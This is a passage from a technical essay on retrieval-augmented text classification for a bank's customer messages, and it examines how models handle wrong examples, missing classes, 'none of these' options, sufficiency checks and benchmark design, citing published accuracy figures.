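Another approach compares the model's answers with and without the retrieved material. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that treats disagreement between the two answers as a sign of conflict and examines those cases further. The method asks the model for its own answer while the retrieved material is still in the prompt, so the material may already have influenced that answer. A separate run without the material avoids this.

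When the answers with and without retrieved examples disagree, the disagreement does not show which is right. On Bodner's bank messages, correct examples fixed 149 of 1,200 answers and spoiled 14, so always going back to the answer without examples would have lowered accuracy. That answer is even less useful for a new class, which may be absent from the model's training data. Comparing the two answers is better suited to picking messages for staff to review.

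Training the reader on flawed context has the least evidence behind it. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) describes a trained component that turns context into small sets of extra weights. On multiple-choice exam questions, a Llama model with this component lost less accuracy than ordinary prompting did when two or four of 16 examples had wrong labels. The experiment did not test new classes, where such training could backfire because a reader that learns to discount examples relies more on its own knowledge, which would not include a procedure the bank devised last week.

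Azizi and colleagues suggest a way to check, without labelled data, whether a model is following class names instead of definitions. The operator asks the same question twice, changing only the class names, and compares the probabilities. If they differ, the names are influencing the answer. Hiding the names from the model removes this influence, but it lowered one model's accuracy from 0.849 to 0.807 on the three standard tasks, where the names were informative. The bank could therefore hide the names only for classes whose rules differ from the ordinary meaning of their names.

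The position of the examples in the prompt can matter too. For Jev, wrong labels that all pointed to one class caused an extra loss of 13.2 points when the examples were inside the class descriptions and 6.8 points when they were in a separate block. Three of six other models showed the same pattern, but two showed the opposite.

Changes to the store need testing, as changes to software do. The bank can run the system on a fixed set of labelled messages before and after each edit and read every message whose label changed. Bodner estimates that a test on 100 to 200 messages ranks two versions correctly 79% to 97% of the time when the difference between them is large, but only 56% to 64% of the time when it is small. Anyone who can edit the store can corrupt it deliberately, so the bank should restrict access and log every change.

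The test also has to use the model that will read the bank's entries, because even correct entries can lower its accuracy. On a set of lease clauses, the model Decider Flash was 98.9% accurate without examples but 28.0% accurate with three correctly labelled examples. With wrong labels on the same examples, it was 96.9% accurate. Bodner could not explain the result.

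## When the right class is missing

Someone at the bank has to notice that a class is needed before an employee can add it to the store. Until then, some messages have no correct entry for the retriever to find. Customers may ask about virtual cards before the bank launches them, and other messages, such as job applications, may never get a class.

Before the virtual card entry exists, the best of the three candidates for "Can I get a card number just for online shopping?" is "order a card". If the prompt limits the model to retrieved labels, any label it chooses will be wrong but will still pass the check against the candidate list.

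A reader that wrongly assigns a request for a virtual card to "order a card" can still give a sensible explanation, because the entry for that class covers customers who want a card. It can also give this answer a high probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the reader scores the three candidates 5, 3 and 3 for a message that asks for a plastic card, and 2, 0 and 0 for the virtual card message. The second set is lower because no candidate fits well, but both give "order a card" a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79.

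Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured this confidence in Jev and two similar models. When the list contained no correct option, the highest probability still averaged between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset. In another test, every list contained five identical copies of a correct option. An even split would give each copy 0.2, but the highest and lowest probabilities differed by 17 to 79 percentage points on average. A model can therefore strongly prefer one option without better evidence for it. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident after the researchers removed the right answer.

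An operator can handle missing classes by setting a minimum similarity, offering a "none of these" option, or separately checking whether the candidates are adequate.

### A minimum similarity

A search returns the k closest entries even if none of them is close. A system with a similarity threshold rejects a message whose best match scores below a set value and sends it to a person. Yoon and colleagues did not test their hydropower pipeline's threshold of 0.46 separately, so it is unclear how many real obligations the threshold discards.

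A threshold of 0.46 would not reject the virtual card message, which has a similarity of 0.58 to "order a card". A threshold of 0.60 would, but it would also reject "The thing you posted me never turned up". That message belongs under "card delivery", but its best similarity might be only 0.44 because it doesn't mention a card. With these scores, no threshold can reject the first message and keep the second.

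The table shows the trade-off with invented figures for 1,000 messages. Fifty are requests for virtual cards, sent before that class exists, and the other 950 belong to classes in the store.

| Threshold | Virtual card messages rejected | Other messages rejected | Share of rejected messages about virtual cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 10 of 950 (1%) | 29% |
| 0.55 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 57 of 950 (6%) | 22% |
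| 0.60 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 152 of 950 (16%) | 16% |
| 0.65 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 323 of 950 (34%) | 12% |

With a threshold of 0.60, staff read 182 messages to find 30 virtual card requests, and the other 20 requests still get a wrong label. The bank can choose a threshold using only its old messages, for example the value that rejects 2% of them, but those messages do not show how many messages from a new class the threshold would catch.

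Thresholds work well for messages on unrelated subjects, such as job applications. They fail on new classes that resemble old ones, because a message from a new class can be closer to an old entry than some members of the old class are. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, found a similar pattern in question answering. They tested whether the number of a question's words that appear in a passage separates questions the passage answers from questions it does not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about something else, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the same passage.

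### A "none of these" option

A "none of these" option lets the reader reject every candidate based on its understanding of the message and the descriptions. Early results with this option were poor. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 BANKING77 messages. With the full list of classes, the model was right on 69.4% of them. With the correct class removed, it answered "none-of-them" for 1.8% of messages when this was one of the options and for 6.2% when the instructions mentioned it instead. On simple reading questions with the right answer removed, it answered "none-of-them" about 80% of the time, compared with 96% to 97% for people.

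The BANKING77 result is partly due to overlap between the dataset's classes. For example, after the class for failed top-ups is removed, "reverted top-up" is still a defensible label for a message about one. The study also found evidence that Llama 3 had already been exposed to the dataset. When the prompt did not mention "none-of-them", the model sometimes wrote a label of its own, with underscores between the words as in the original dataset, even though the researchers had replaced them with hyphens in the prompt.

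The newer models in Munot's test chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random and plainly wrong. They chose it 79% to 88% of the time when the options were passages on subjects related to the question, and 7% to 37% of the time for human rights cases in which none of ten listed articles had been violated. A virtual card request before the launch is more like the legal cases, because "order a card" is a plausible answer.

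Adding a "none-of-them" option can also make a model reject correct candidates. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 lost little or no accuracy when this option replaced one of the wrong answers. But on a hard task about equations in scientific papers, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.3% and Gemma's from 20.4% to 10.1%.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, tested an "out of scope" option on messages to a working customer service system with 42 classes. A small trained classifier proposed three classes, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model read their descriptions and picked one or answered "out of scope". The Llama model caught 40% of the messages that belonged to no class without fine-tuning, and 70% with it. In both cases, only about half of the messages it labelled out of scope belonged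 to no class.

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned the model without any real out-of-scope messages. They took about five messages from each class and used each one in two prompts. One prompt listed the classifier's three proposals, with the message's class as the right answer, and the other listed three randomly chosen wrong classes, with "out of scope" as the right answer. This gives the model practice at rejecting a whole list, which Amazon's REIC reader never got because its training prompts always included the true class.

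On this system, fine-tuning raised accuracy on messages that did belong to a class from 76.8% to 85.6%. On three public chatbot datasets, it lowered that accuracy by 0.2, 5.2 and 6.3 points. Methods also differ in how they balance catching out-of-scope messages against labelling the others correctly. On one of the public datasets, an earlier method caught 95% of out-of-scope messages but labelled only 41% of the others correctly, while Zaera and colleagues' system caught 75% and labelled 56% correctly.

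Random wrong classes are easier to reject than a retriever's wrong candidates, which resemble the message. A bank that fine-tunes its reader could make the training more realistic by removing the correct class from each message's real candidate list instead of using random classes.

### DeepTaxon and unknown species

*DeepTaxon*, the system for identifying species from images, takes its "new species" training examples from real retrieval failures. For each photograph, it retrieves 16 of 10,000 species, with four pictures of each. The model compares them in writing, then picks one of the species or labels the photograph as a new species. In training, the correct answer was "new" whenever the retriever had missed the right species. This rule labelled 16,912 of the 76,621 examples in the main training stage as "new" without annotators.

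The researchers tested the system on photographs of known species and on images from six other collections, using only those collections' categories that were absent from the store. They compared it with an image classifier that rejects a photograph when the highest probability it gives any class is below a threshold. They set the threshold in two ways, one that preserves the classifier's accuracy on known species and one that may reduce it by up to 5% of its value. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for the unknown categories is the percentage of images declared new.

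| Images | Classifier, accuracy preserved | Classifier, small loss allowed | Original model with retrieval | DeepTaxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | 39.3 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 60.1 |
| Unknown butterflies | 0.4 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Unknown dogs | 1.7 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 42.9 |
| Unknown flowers | 1.7 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.4 |
| Food | 23.2 | 74.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Cars | 46.4 | 77.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
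| Aircraft | 59.3 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 |

DeepTaxon outperformed the classifier on every row, but it still gave a known species' name to 84% of the unknown butterflies. Even without fine-tuning, the model could recognise that an aircraft is not a species. The comparison with thresholds is not quite fair, because DeepTaxon could look up 400,000 stored photographs that the classifier was never given. The researchers also did not test a threshold on the retriever's own similarities, which would be the closest equivalent to the hydropower rule.

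In the study, the closest species was the right one for 34.6% of photographs, and the right species was among the 16 candidates for 79.8%, but the final accuracy was 60.1%. Retrieval misses and wrong decisions by the model therefore each account for about half of the errors. With 32 candidates, the right species was among them for 86.5% of photographs, but accuracy rose only to 61.6%.

All these results are for images, so the percentages don't apply to text. But the pattern matches Munot's results, in which models easily rejected unrelated options but rarely rejected plausible ones.

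In DeepTaxon, "new" means that the right species is not among the retrieved candidates, though it may still be in the store. A model that followed the training rule perfectly would call 20% of the known species new. A bank's reader has the same limitation, because it can't distinguish a retrieval miss from a missing class using its prompt alone. The bank can tell the two cases apart by rerunning every "none of these" message with all its classes in the prompt. If the reader rejects the full list too, the class is probably missing.

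### Judging whether the candidates are enough

A model can also check the retrieved material in a separate step, before the reader answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient if it contains everything needed to answer the question definitively. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements of sufficiency for 93% of 115 questions with accompanying documents, without being told the correct answers.

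They then used these questions to test whether models decline to answer when the documents fall short.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient documents | Wrong answers, insufficient documents | Declined, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

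The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 63 questions with sufficient documents and 52 without. Still, every model gave more wrong answers when the documents were insufficient, even though it declined to answer at least half of those questions.

Documents can also discourage a model from declining to answer. In Joren and colleagues' larger tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later account of the work, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The 66.1% covers only questions whose documents were insufficient, and these may be harder. A classifier faces a similar danger because its prompt always contains plausible descriptions.

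These models date from 2024, but smaller recent ones have the same problem. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions. Several of the more cautious ones also refused many answerable questions. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered 40.7% of the unanswerable questions and refused 27.0% of the answerable ones.

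Chen, Hua and Xiao therefore built a separate scorer, RINSE, that judges the documents before the main model runs. It adds up three signals: whether the documents cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the documents as sufficient when given them together. On matched pairs, RINSE ranked sufficient documents above insufficient ones at a rate of 0.837, compared with 0.784 for a frontier model asked directly and 0.540 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. However, a bank receives messages without matched pairs, so it would need a single cut-off for all of them, which is harder than ranking two versions of the same case.

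A sufficiency check has a further weakness in classification, because Joren and colleagues count context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even an incorrect one. If the "order a card" entry reads "The customer wants a new card", it supports a plausible label for the virtual card message, so the message will pass the check even when the judge applies the definition correctly. The check works only if the old entry specifies its limits, for example that it covers plastic cards.

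Rejecting every message that fails the check would also discard correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, partly from their own knowledge and partly by guessing. A bank's reader could likewise choose the right label from a class name when the description leaves out the customer's particular case. When Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence, the share of correct answers among the questions the models answered rose by 2 to 10 points.

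They had less success training a model to decline. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, 400 of which had the answer "I don't know". On one dataset, the model declined 11.8% of questions before fine-tuning and about 2% afterwards. Fine-tuning worked better for Zaera and colleagues, perhaps because it is easier to see that a message fits none of three descriptions than that a fact is missing from several documents.

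A system can also search again when the retrieved material is insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system that keeps searching until it has enough to answer. Further searches can find a class that earlier ones missed, but only if someone has already written it.

### Benchmarks with a closed list

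Many classification benchmarks include only inputs that belong to a listed class, so a system loses no accuracy by being unable to answer "none of these". Wu and colleagues define their task this way, and their reader model must choose one of the retrieved classes. One of their datasets, CLINC150, also includes requests outside its 150 classes to test whether systems recognise them, but they used only the requests that fit a class.

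The effect on the reported accuracy is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of messages with no class in the store, a the accuracy on the other messages, and r the share of unlisted messages that the system correctly rejects. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − u) × a + u × r.

A system that must choose a listed class has r = 0, so it mislabels every message that fits none of the listed classes. Wu and colleagues' small reader was 77.5% accurate on BANKING77. If 10% of a bank's messages fit none of the classes, the reader's accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 0.775, or about 70%.

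A "none of these" option raises r but may lower a, because the reader will sometimes reject the right class. It improves overall accuracy only if the gain, u × r, exceeds the loss, (1 − u) times the drop in a. If 2% of messages have no class and the option catches half of them, the gain is one point, and a drop of just over one point in accuracy on the other messages cancels it. A bank may still want the option, because staff can use the rejected messages to find missing classes.

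The 2024 study proposes OmniAccuracy, which averages accuracy with the correct class present and accuracy with it removed. On BANKING77, GPT-4o scores 69.4 with the correct class present, but its OmniAccuracy is 36.3. Equal weights imply that half of all messages fit no listed class, which is far more than most banks would receive. If 2% of messages fit no listed class, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 68%. The weights should match the share of such messages that the operator receives.

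Benchmarks that include inputs from unlisted classes can still overstate a system's performance if those inputs are unrelated to the listed classes. DeepTaxon would look nearly perfect if the unlisted inputs were only cars and aircraft, and poor if they were only butterflies.

The bank can build a more realistic test from data it already has. It removes one class's entry from the store, along with any mention of that class in the other entries. It then runs its labelled messages and counts how many from the removed class the reader rejects, and how many from other classes it rejects by mistake. Repeating this for each class shows how well the reader detects each one's absence. The mentions have to be deleted because they can give the reader a clue it would not have for a class nobody has thought of yet. For example, if "order a card" is removed, the "virtual card request" entry might still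 say that plastic cards belong there.
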